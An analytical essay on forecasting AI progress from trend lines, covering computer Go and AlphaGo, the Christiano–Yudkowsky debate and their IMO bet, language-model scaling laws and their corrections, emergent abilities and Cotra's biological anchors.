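Grace (2013) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades. MIRI, the research institute Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, released the report on 2 August 2013 (MIRI, 2013), more than two years before AlphaGo first played a professional.

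The data were patchy. From the late 1980s to 2000, the winner of a yearly computer tournament was given a large handicap against strong teenagers. The programs gained slightly less than a stone a year, but progress was uneven. The record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and didn't change in another three. For the years from 2005, Grace used ratings from an online Go server, which also showed progress of about a stone a year. For the earliest years she relied on guesses by a programmer and a Go wiki, and the programmer warned that the early data were poor.

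A separate check suggests a slower trend. At the end of 1997 the leading program, Handtalk, played three opponents of about 6 dan with an 11-stone handicap and won two of the games, a result that implies a strength of about 6 kyu according to computer-go.info. By 2012 the best programs were at 4 to 5 dan. That is a gain of 9 or 10 stones in fifteen years, or at most two-thirds of a stone a year. Both endpoints are rough, and different rating systems could explain some of the difference, but "one stone a year" is best read as a round number.

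Grace didn't forecast when a program would beat the best humans, and she gave no prediction interval. But anyone could have worked out a date, since a program that started at 4 to 5 dan in 2012 and gained a stone a year would reach 9 dan in 2016 or 2017.

### From six years ahead to ten

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued about AlphaGo in a conversation that Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky later published. They disagreed about whether AI would transform the world gradually or abruptly. Christiano expected AI to develop like semiconductors, aeroplanes and most other technologies. Yudkowsky thought AI could cross a threshold and then improve very quickly, and he saw AlphaGo as the kind of event that believers in gradual progress had failed to expect.

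Christiano began with Grace's trend. He said DeepMind estimated that the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui was four to five stones stronger than the best programs of 2012. He counted this as four years of progress and attributed one stone to greater computing power during play. By these figures, that version was almost exactly on Grace's trend line. It was also within one or two stones of the best humans, so he didn't consider surpassing them a large jump.

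He then conceded that this made AlphaGo look less impressive than it was, because the first superhuman version was a prototype that was still improving fast. He thought it was better to look at DeepMind's best system. He called it AlphaZero, but the paper he linked to describes AlphaGo Zero, the October 2017 program whose training run also marks the end of the fast growth in compute. AlphaGo Zero was about eight stones stronger than the first AlphaGo. That put DeepMind 7 to 10 stones ahead of the trend. He thought compute explained about three of those stones, and concluded that DeepMind was "maybe" six years ahead of schedule.

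Yudkowsky distrusted stones as a unit of progress. He asked what a chart of chess progress would look like if it measured handicaps in pawns, and whether professional players are as close together in Elo as they are in stones. Going from amateur 5 dan to professional 9 dan in four years seemed to him an enormous leap. Christiano answered that by "stone" he meant only a fixed number of Elo points, and Yudkowsky accepted this clarification.

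Christiano then redid the calculation in Elo and got a larger number. He put DeepMind's best system about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs and the earlier rate of progress at about 200 points a year:

3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress

16 − 5 years elapsed = 11 years ahead of schedule

He subtracted at least two years for better hardware during play, and a little more because ratings from games between versions of the same program exaggerate differences at the top. That left 7 to 9 years. In a later addition he gave 10 years as his best guess, "a lot bigger than 5", but didn't explain why it was higher than the range he had calculated.

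The rate of 200 points a year matters more than these deductions. One stone a year at DeepMind's conversion is 230 points, and the slower trend since Handtalk is about 145:

| Assumed trend | Elo points a year | Years of progress in 3,200 points | Years ahead of schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stone a year (Grace) | 230 | 13.9 | 8.9 |
| Christiano's rate | 200 | 16.0 | 11.0 |
| Handtalk in 1997 to the best programs of 2012 | 145 | 22.0 | 17.0 |

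On any of these rates, DeepMind's best system was far ahead of the trend.

### Two replies to the charge of hindsight

Yudkowsky's worry about stones was part of a more general objection. He suspected that somebody had searched the past "until they found a hindsightful metric" on which AlphaGo looked predictable. He made the same objection about technology in general, arguing that people who like smooth graphs can always find an industry that has one.

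Christiano replied that the Go graph was not made with hindsight, because it dated from 2014. It was actually from 2013, which strengthens his point. He also argued that smooth progress is the rule. He said that he and others had looked at every example they could find, and that hardly anyone could name a technology with the kind of sudden impact Yudkowsky expected from AI.

The first reply answers the part of the objection that concerns the measure. Grace chose to measure progress in stones before there was an AlphaGo result to explain. She also anticipated the problem, writing that progress which is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by another, and she advised readers to trust competitions and problems singled out early over retrospective studies. Her line also makes the 2017 system look like a big departure from the trend, so it would be a poor choice for anyone trying to hide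 the jump.

But Grace didn't explain how to convert stones into victories over the world's best players, so hindsight can still influence that conversion. The trend reaches the top professionals in 2016 or 2017 if measured in stones, but later if measured in Elo. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) puts Lee Sedol at around 3,500 Elo points and the best programs before AlphaGo slightly below 2,200. At 200 points a year, closing that gap of about 1,300 points would take six and a half years, which means 2018 at the earliest if we count from 2012 and about 2022 if we count from 2015. So Yudkowsky was right that the choice of unit matters, and someone defending the trend after the match would naturally prefer stones.

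The second reply is weaker, because giving more smooth examples doesn't rule out that they were selected. Christiano would have needed a sample chosen without regard to how smooth the trends were. AI Impacts' survey of discontinuities doesn't qualify, because AI Impacts was looking for jumps. Chess, which Christiano had brought up first, does support him. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found only one notable jump in the ratings, in 2008, worth four years of progress, and even that was partly an artefact. Grace noticed that when a strong new program appeared, the Swedish association that compiled the ratings had also started using faster computers, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points.

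When Christiano asked for examples besides nuclear weapons, Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers' first aeroplane. He added that one could surely draw a graph on which nuclear weapons look like business as usual, for instance by dividing destruction by the spending of the whole arms industry. Christiano replied that aeroplanes had to get much better before they mattered. By this point they were arguing about economic and military impact, which the Go data have no bearing on.

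### Whether anyone using the trend should have been surprised

Many people were astonished when AlphaGo won. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, had said that such a victory was about a decade away. But as Brundage pointed out, nobody had surveyed experts rigorously, and some had expected it sooner. Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved a form of poker, said in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away.

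The people who extended the trend did better than Coulom. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated computer Go progress and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years, which was off by one year. This dated forecast from a trend line is better evidence than anything either side said in 2021. Yamashita had some luck, because progress slowed in the following years. Brundage thought Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date if he had repeated the exercise in 2015.

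That slowdown also explains why AlphaGo looked like a sudden jump even though it was close to the line from 2012. The version that played Fan Hui was rated well over 3,000, more than 800 points above its rivals. That gap equals at least four years of progress at Christiano's rate.

The strength of AlphaGo Zero is a different matter. Farmer and Lafond's formula can supply the prediction interval that Grace left out. With thirty years of data and a forecast five years ahead, the 90% interval extends about four times the yearly volatility on either side:

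1.645 × √(5 + 25/30) × volatility ≈ 4.0 × volatility

AlphaGo Zero was about 8.9 stones above Grace's line, so it falls outside the interval unless the volatility was at least 2.2 stones a year. The most uneven changes she mentions, a gain of four stones in one year and none in three others, have a standard deviation of 2.0. That is surely too high for the whole series, because it is calculated only from the extremes. By this test, a program beating Lee Sedol in 2016 should not have surprised someone who relied on the trend, but the strength of DeepMind's programs eighteen months later should have.

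### How much of the jump came from compute

Even if Christiano and Yudkowsky had agreed on the size of the jump, they could still have disagreed about whether it needed a new idea. Brundage, writing the day before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, thought hardware had been critical. Leading programs had played on laptops with two-core processors at an event in November 2014, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs against Fan Hui.

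DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware. With 48 processors and one GPU, it scored around 2,200, only slightly above existing programs. With 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs, it scored well over 3,000. Going from 1 to 280 GPUs is about eight doublings, so each doubling added roughly 100 points. Grace had reported about the same gain per doubling for other Go programs in 2013. A reader of her report could therefore have roughly predicted how much 280 GPUs would improve AlphaGo's score, but not that a company would spend so much on a board game.

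Brundage extended this relation to the longer thinking time of the Lee Sedol match and got a rating of about 3,500 for AlphaGo, roughly Lee's level. He gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning, and it won. The victory doesn't show that the extrapolation was right, because DeepMind had also improved the program between the matches.

New methods mattered too. AlphaGo combined neural networks with the search technique that earlier programs used, and Brundage noted that its networks outplayed all existing programs even without the search. Compute during play explains less of the later progress. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) said that exponential growth in AlphaGo's hardware had brought at most linear gains in Elo, and that doing better would require better algorithms. By October 2017, DeepMind's programs had improved by about eight stones. OpenAI found that AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero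 the following year with an eighth of the training compute.

Christiano may have deducted too much for compute. Grace's trend of one stone a year already includes ordinary hardware progress, which she thought accounted for about half of it, or 2.5 stones in five years. So hardware can explain a departure from the trend only if it grew faster than usual. If the three stones Christiano deducted were for all the hardware added since 2012, the trend already included most of them. Grace's estimate of one-half may be high, since hardware that doubles every two years would add only about one stone in five years at 100 points a doubling. Even then, some of the deduction would be double counting.

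The trend described what small teams could do with ordinary computers, and DeepMind changed both conditions at once. Brundage reports that game-AI experts had generally agreed about a year earlier that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company would speed up progress in Go. They had identified what would cause a departure from the trend, which the line itself did not show.

### Predictions in advance

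The argument resumed in a comment thread in November 2021. Yudkowsky had written that a certain kind of gradualist gets "caught flatfooted" by results like AlphaGo. Christiano objected that nobody could tell who had been surprised unless both of them stated predictions beforehand, and he offered to bet on any question about AI, science or technology. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano should also put his expectations on record. He credited Dario Amodei with predicting the success of OpenAI's language models in advance, and said that in hindsight someone can always draw a straight line "once they know which graph to draw."

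Christiano had a good answer to this. If many measures look plausible beforehand and only some turn out to be smooth, then a gradualist should give each of them a higher probability of staying smooth than Yudkowsky would. That turns the objection from hindsight into a long list of possible bets. He suggested events that Yudkowsky considered 20% likely and he considered 5% likely. After five such events, the evidence would favour one of them as follows:

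none happens: (0.95/0.80)^5 ≈ 2.4 to 1 for Christiano

one happens: (0.20/0.05) × (0.80/0.95)^4 ≈ 2.0 to 1 for Yudkowsky

They never assembled such a list. Yudkowsky said that both of them would extrapolate straight lines in the near term while those were available, and that he thought a trend might continue or might break. Someone who holds that view loses little credibility when a trend continues and gains little when one breaks.

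They did find two topics, economic growth and mathematics. Yudkowsky thought very fast economic growth before any AI catastrophe was more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano later put the chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045 at 25%, but admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until just before the end of the world.

### The Olympiad bet

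The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students attempt six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. Christiano first said that an AI gold medal was "significantly more than 5 years away" and put the chance at about 1% for 2024 and, when asked, less than 4% for the end of 2025. Someone mentioned that the forecast for a related question on the site Metaculus was about 8%, and Yudkowsky doubled that to get his own estimate of at least 16%.

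Christiano then looked at past contests and found that four correct answers out of six had won gold more often than he remembered. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (February 2022), he gave a final probability of 8% for gold in any contest from 2022 to 2025, against Yudkowsky's 16%. He also gave 4% for solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth, and fixed the rule for identifying it in advance.

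Christiano stated beforehand how much credit each outcome would earn. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit, so someone who had trusted them equally should then favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), about an eighth of a bit. A commenter thought two to one was far too strong a conclusion to draw from a question neither of them had thought much about, and Christiano largely agreed.

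On 12 July 2025, days before the last contest that counted, traders on Manifold's prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* put the chance at 45%. A week later, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold standard. A researcher quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) said the model had worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access. Google DeepMind announced an equal result two days after OpenAI. *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (Axios, 2025) reported that the Olympiad certified Google's result, while OpenAI had not entered the competition and released its result itself. Christiano's terms allowed companies to grade themselves, provided the grading was defensible. He confirmed that the event had happened, and the market resolved to yes.

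Both systems scored 35 points out of 42 and failed only the sixth problem, according to Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Solving five problems was just enough for gold that year. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) attributes the result to bad luck with the questions, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. With slightly different problems, the same systems could have missed gold, and Yudkowsky would have lost the bet even though AI was just as capable.

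Shortly before the result, Christiano wrote that he had overestimated how hard tasks were in a field he knew well, and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the forecast he disagreed with most. He added that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, so the low forecast was not entirely a mistake about the contest. The bet was never a very useful test of trend lines, as Christiano had said in 2022, because AI theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate.

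## Scaling laws: from compute to what a model can do

Garfinkel expected AI progress to slow as the growth of compute slowed. Whether he was right depends on how much training with more compute improves a model. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured this by fitting a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its training data or its training compute. Dario Amodei, who had co-written the 2018 compute analysis, guided the project. A scaling law has compute on the horizontal axis, where the trend lines in the earlier cases had dates, so it predicts how well a model trained with a given amount of compute will do but not when anyone will build it.

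### The formula

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that gave that token a 20% chance has a loss of 1.61, and one that gave it 50% has a loss of 0.69. Researchers average the loss over a long test text.

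Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When compute was the limiting factor and they spent it efficiently, the loss followed a power law, with *C* measured in petaflop/s-days:

loss = (3.1 × 10^8 / *C*)^0.050

On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with a slope of −0.05. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3.4%, and multiplying it by ten lowers the loss by 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. Similar formulas hold for the number of parameters (with an exponent of 0.076) and the number of training tokens (0.095). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes these small exponents as diminishing returns, since each doubling of model size or data lowers the loss by only a few percent.

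The law for compute fitted data spanning eight powers of ten with no sign of bending, but Kaplan and colleagues showed that it had to fail eventually. They recommended increasing the amount of training text only slowly as compute grows, and their law for data limits how low the loss can go with a given amount of text. At about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, the law for compute predicts a loss below that limit, so at least one of the two laws must break down by that point. They described this point as "many orders of magnitude away" and warned that their estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Four months later OpenAI released GPT-3, which had used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, more than a third of the estimated 10,000.

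Kaplan and colleagues estimated in advance where their trend line should stop working, which few forecasters do. The warning was useful, but their estimate depended on how much text efficient training needs, and they got that wrong.

### A good fit and bad advice on model size

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is now in operations, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. A fixed budget can therefore pay for a large model that reads little text or a smaller one that reads more. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as *C*^0.73 and the best amount of text as *C*^0.27. With ten times as much compute, a developer should make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

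Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Nvidia and Microsoft's October 2021 model had 530 billion, but developers trained all three on roughly 300 billion tokens.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that parameters and training text should grow at about the same rate. They estimated the exponent for model size in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. They predicted that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would be about four times smaller than Gopher and trained on about four times more text. They then trained such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. On 62 tasks from the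 BIG-bench collection, it averaged 65.1%, compared with Gopher's 54.4%.

That was an out-of-sample test, although it compared only two large models. Hoffmann and colleagues also cautioned that Chinchilla might have predicted text better partly because its much larger training set contained some of the test passages.

The mistake in the earlier work is instructive because the fit was so good. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced it and then corrected the set-up step by step, using more than 900 training runs. These are their results for one of two text collections:

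| Set-up | Exponent for model size | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Also counting the compute of the last layer | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Tuning the settings to each model size, without the decay | 0.497 | 0.997 |

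The first row reproduces the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues first measured and then adjusted to 0.73 to allow for inefficient batch sizes. It has the best fit in the table and the exponent furthest from the corrected value.

All three errors affected small models more than large ones. Kaplan and colleagues left out the compute used by a model's last layer, so their compute totals were about 10% too low for the larger models and about 90% too low for the smallest. They also raised the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) gradually over the first 1.6 billion tokens. Small models should have finished training by then, so they seemed to need more text than they did. Finally, they used the same large batches of text for every model, which left the small ones with only a few hundred adjustments. Such errors change the slope of the line without scattering the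 points around it, so R² does not reveal them.

Hoffmann and colleagues had instead attributed the difference to the learning rate, which they said should fall on a schedule matched to each run. Porian and colleagues found that matching the schedule had little effect. So the 2022 correction was right about model size but mostly wrong about why the earlier result differed.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) shows how the range of model sizes contributed to the 2020 study's error. It used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to simulate models as small as those in that study, left out the same parameters when counting their size, and got an exponent close to the study's 0.73. Small models that follow the correct law can therefore give nearly the same wrong exponent when their size is counted this way.

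Extending the line made the error much larger. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the original line with the 0.88 exponent gives about 3.8 trillion parameters, 54 times as many as Chinchilla had. The adjusted recommendation was also too high, but by less.

### Small differences in loss

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss itself, with a constant for the part of language that no model can predict. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated it from 240 data points that they recovered from a published chart:

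loss = 1.817 + 482 / *N*^0.348 + 2,085 / *D*^0.366

The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as it reads more text. The formula shows what the bad advice cost:

| Model | Constant | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Gopher's main problem was that it was trained on too little text. By the same formula, a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute. That is a serious waste of money, but at the recent growth rate of 5-fold a year, training compute doubles in about five months. This may be why nobody noticed the mistake for two years. Larger models' loss still fell roughly as expected, even though the advice drawn from the same experiments was wrong.

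The two totals differ by only 1.3%, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU and 10.7 higher on BIG-bench. The loss may not fully account for these higher scores, because the models also differed in their optimizer and mix of training text.

Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated the formula because the published version fitted the data poorly. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for one exponent. An interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and they had probably made fewer than 500. Their fitting program had stopped too early because they had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. By their formula, the best ratio at Chinchilla's scale was about 70 tokens per parameter, but they had trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected formula gives about 20, which agrees with their other two methods.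 The main conclusion still holds because three methods and a test supported it, and only one of the methods was faulty.

Researchers are still revising these formulas. *Skaling* (2026) compares several on past training runs, some of them far outside the range used for fitting. In its four tests of this kind, the form of equation that Hoffmann and colleagues used explained 95% to 99.5% of the variation, but its errors were three to seven times larger far outside the fitted range than inside it. The paper's own formula reduced the far error from 9.8 to 1.6 in one of those tests. In another, it halved the error inside the range but only reduced the far error from 2.5 to 2.3.

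### What OpenAI predicted for GPT-4

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company used a scaling law to predict GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using any partial results. The loss was measured on OpenAI's own computer code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of smaller models trained in the same way, each with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. If Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute is right, that limit is about 2 × 10^21 operations.

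OpenAI also tried to predict how well GPT-4 would write code. It used HumanEval, a set of programming problems. A model passes a problem if its code works. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, divided the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded a prediction for each group before GPT-4's training ended. It based these predictions on models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute.

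OpenAI describes its prediction for loss as highly accurate, and on its chart GPT-4 falls almost exactly on the line. It calls its prediction for the third-easiest group of problems, which it also charts, very accurate. Predictions for the other five groups performed "almost as well", except that GPT-4 scored lower than predicted on the easiest one. The report gives no numerical errors or prediction intervals for these forecasts, so readers cannot check them the way they could check Moore's forecast.

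This is still better evidence than a line fitted afterwards. OpenAI chose the measure, the method and the data in advance, and it extended the line for loss over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. But it published the predictions only with the results, so outsiders cannot know whether it made others that failed. OpenAI also controlled how all the models were trained and had already decided how much compute GPT-4 would get. Someone forecasting the whole field has no such control and must also predict the growth of compute, which depends on budgets, competitors and chip supplies.

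The GPT-4 Technical Report mentions one task on which extrapolation would have failed. In Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models did worse on this task as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Thirty correct steps

OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate rather than the percentage of problems solved, and a simple model shows why the logarithm works better.

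Suppose a task requires 30 steps, all of which must be right, and errors on different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 0.90^30 = 4% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 0.99^30 = 74% of the time. Now suppose that the error rate per step halves whenever compute grows tenfold, which is smooth progress with no jumps:

| Compute | Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task | −ln(success rate) |
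|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.12% | 6.7 |
| 10 | 90% | 4.2% | 3.2 |
| 100 | 95% | 21% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 97.5% | 47% | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 98.75% | 69% | 0.38 |

The fourth success rate is hard to guess from the first two. But the last column roughly halves from each row to the next, so it is easy to extrapolate. Continuing the pattern from the first three rows gives about 0.75 for the fourth, which means a success rate of 47%. The OpenAI researchers fitted a power law to this quantity.

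The method works only with success rates above zero. The model in the first row succeeds about once in 800 attempts, so it has an 88% chance of failing all of 100 attempts, and a tester would probably conclude that it cannot do the task. OpenAI therefore kept only problems that every model used in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. This excludes tasks that no current model can do, which are the ones people most want forecasts for.

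Treating errors as independent is also a simplification. A model will do better than the figures in the table if it corrects its own mistakes, or if its mistakes are concentrated on a few hard problems.

### Emergent abilities

By early 2022, researchers had noticed that they could predict a model's loss more easily than its abilities. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) called this combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities paradoxical and discussed its policy implications. Predictable returns encourage companies to build larger models, but companies struggle to foresee the effects of releasing them because the models' abilities are hard to predict.

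In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected examples of abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. They called these abilities emergent and inferred that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. GPT-3 models, for instance, scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication until training compute reached 2 × 10^22 operations, and then scored well above chance. LaMDA, a similar family of models from Google, needed about 10^23. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, but those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

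People can mistake a flat trend line for a permanent limit. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that its design might be the cause and proposed training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute.

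The examples in Wei and colleagues' list may look more abrupt than they were, because there were few models to compare. Compute rose 13-fold from the second-largest GPT-3 model, which had 13 billion parameters, to the full version, with no model in between. For Gopher, the last step was 38-fold. Of the 22 entries in the list with a stated scale, 15 fall between 10^23 and 10^24 operations, where many of the largest models of the time were. An ability that developed gradually across such a gap between models would have appeared in the list as a jump.

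In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that emergence was a "mirage". As *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts, they wrote that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while continuous metrics show smooth and predictable change. In the 30-step task, for example, a measure that gives credit only for a perfect answer hides the improvement in each step.

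Wei and colleagues had partly conceded this a year earlier. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already improving in small models whose scores were still at chance. But they gave two reasons not to treat this as the whole explanation. Some of the jumps occurred on classification tasks, where a model picks a label, so there are no partly correct answers for the score to miss. They also couldn't use the smooth improvement in loss to predict the scale at which the score would start to rise.

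Later evidence supports their caution by showing that sudden improvements do not always disappear under a continuous measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored partly trained models on MMLU and C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, with two continuous measures. These were the probability the model gave to the correct answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. On both, as with accuracy, performance stayed flat until the training loss fell below a threshold and then improved.

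For forecasting, whether the jumps can be predicted from smaller models matters more than whether they are real. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) measured success finely enough to detect progress that ordinary tests miss. The paper acknowledged that it had only fitted curves to the tasks with emergent behaviour and that there was still "a long way to go" before performance on them could be predicted. Its largest model had 2.4 billion parameters, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), which points out that most emergent abilities appear in larger models. The survey also describes work that used simpler proxy tasks to predict performance later in training, and found that emergent abilities were harder to predict than others, but not impossible.

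*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) set a harder test, using an "emergence law" fitted only to models still at chance on a task to predict when larger models would rise above chance. The tasks were MMLU, school mathematics, common-sense questions and judging whether sentences are grammatical. The 3-billion-parameter model never rose above chance on any of them, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models did by the end of their training. The paper reports that the law accurately predicted the point of emergence. But the prediction was made after the fact, on tasks chosen because larger models were already known to have learned them. Someone forecasting a future model's abilities would also have to consider tasks it might never learn.

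Multiple-choice tests add a further complication because scores depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers as well as the right one, and a scaling law for overall loss doesn't provide these. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and a wrong one 3%, with the rest going to text that isn't an answer. A larger model might give them 4% and 5%. It is twice as likely to produce the right answer, but a scorer who looks for the most likely option still marks it wrong. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) proposes designing future tests so that scores change predictably with scale, but this wouldn't help forecast abilities that people want to measure for reasons other than predictability.

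### Which loss corresponds to which ability

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares consider this gap the main problem with forecasting AI from trend lines. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that extending a steady line by a year or two often works. But they object that nobody knows which point on the line corresponds to the real-world events people want to predict. Their example is perplexity, a measure of prediction error equal to *e* raised to the power of the loss. They argue that one can forecast a model's perplexity, but must train the model and test it to learn how well it plays chess.

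Gopher and Chinchilla show how hard it is to predict a model's abilities from its loss. On a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, Gopher had a perplexity of 7.75 and Chinchilla 7.16. A forecaster could not have worked out from those two numbers that Chinchilla would score 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU. OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 show this even more clearly, because most of them had about the same loss after pre-training. Much of their improvement came from post-training, which a scaling law for pre-training loss leaves out.

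The average score over many tasks can be predictable even if the results on single tasks are not. For example, a benchmark might have 100 tasks, each of which models fail completely below some threshold of compute and do perfectly above it. If the thresholds are independent and spread evenly over five powers of ten on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 20 points to the average score, with a standard deviation of four points. A forecaster can then predict the average to within about seven points nine times out of ten, but can give only a 20% chance that the next tenfold increase will be enough for any single task.

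The combined score from Ho and colleagues suggests that real averages can behave this way, although their hindcast slightly underestimated later progress. OpenAI's forecasts for HumanEval were also averages over groups of problems. The reply weakens the claim that nothing useful follows from a trend line. If most tasks in a large and varied collection will become possible within a few years, a company or government can prepare for that without knowing which will come first.

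Averaging over many tasks does not answer the objection when one particular ability matters. Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about the ability to kill everyone, and an average over exam questions doesn't show the threshold for that. Kaplan and colleagues made a similar point in 2020, when they compared the loss to the economy, whose smooth overall growth doesn't show which technologies produce it. An average also stays regular only if the thresholds for the remaining tasks are spread like those already passed. People usually choose benchmark tasks so that current models can do some of them, which makes a benchmark a poor sample of everything a future model might do.

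### Biological anchors

To turn a compute trend into a date for powerful AI, a forecaster has to estimate how much compute such AI needs. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in 1988. He estimated that the human brain performs about 10^13 operations a second, projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, and expected human-level AI at around the same time. Supercomputers passed that speed several years before 2010, but human-level AI did not follow.

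Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors applied the same idea much more carefully. She asked when a developer would be able to afford enough compute to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Her estimate combined three quantities: the compute needed for training with 2020 methods, the rate at which better algorithms would reduce that need, and the growth in the amount of compute developers could afford. She estimated the first quantity using six comparisons with biology and existing neural networks. Their median requirements ranged from 10^28 operations, based on what a human brain computes in a lifetime, to 10^41, based on evolution. The combined forecast had a median date of around 2050.

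Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in 2026, when 2050 seemed much too late to him, and mainly blamed the second quantity. Cotra had relied on a study by Hernandez and a colleague, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet at recognising images had halved every 16 months. She assumed that the requirement for transformative AI would halve more slowly, every two to three and a half years. Alexander thought that even the 16-month figure was far too slow, but that it had been the best measurement available. He thought her other inputs were more or less right.

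His verdict is plausible, but the choice between her figure and the published one can explain little of the error. Over the six years from 2020 to 2026, the compute requirement falls 23-fold if it halves every 16 months, 8-fold if it halves every two years, and about 3-fold if it halves every three and a half years. The first reduction is 3 to 7 times as large as the other two, a gap that training compute growing 5-fold a year closes in 8 to 14 months. Algorithms for language models must therefore have improved much faster than the image-recognition study suggested, or another input was wrong too.

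The first quantity is the most uncertain, and nobody can check it yet. The medians of the six comparisons differ by thirteen powers of ten. Even if compute kept growing 5-fold a year, it would take almost 19 years to grow from the lowest median to the highest. This is the problem that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, expressed in operations instead of loss. The uncertainty also leaves a lot of room for judgment. Another forecaster, who replaced the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet with his own at the time, remembers getting a median of about 2030.

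## Benchmark scores: forecasts recorded before the results

A benchmark score measures what a model can do, so forecasters who predict one don't have to convert compute or loss into an ability. They can record a score, a date and an interval before the result is known. Several groups have done this since 2021. For some of the same benchmarks, we can also calculate whether a trend line would have done better than the forecasters.

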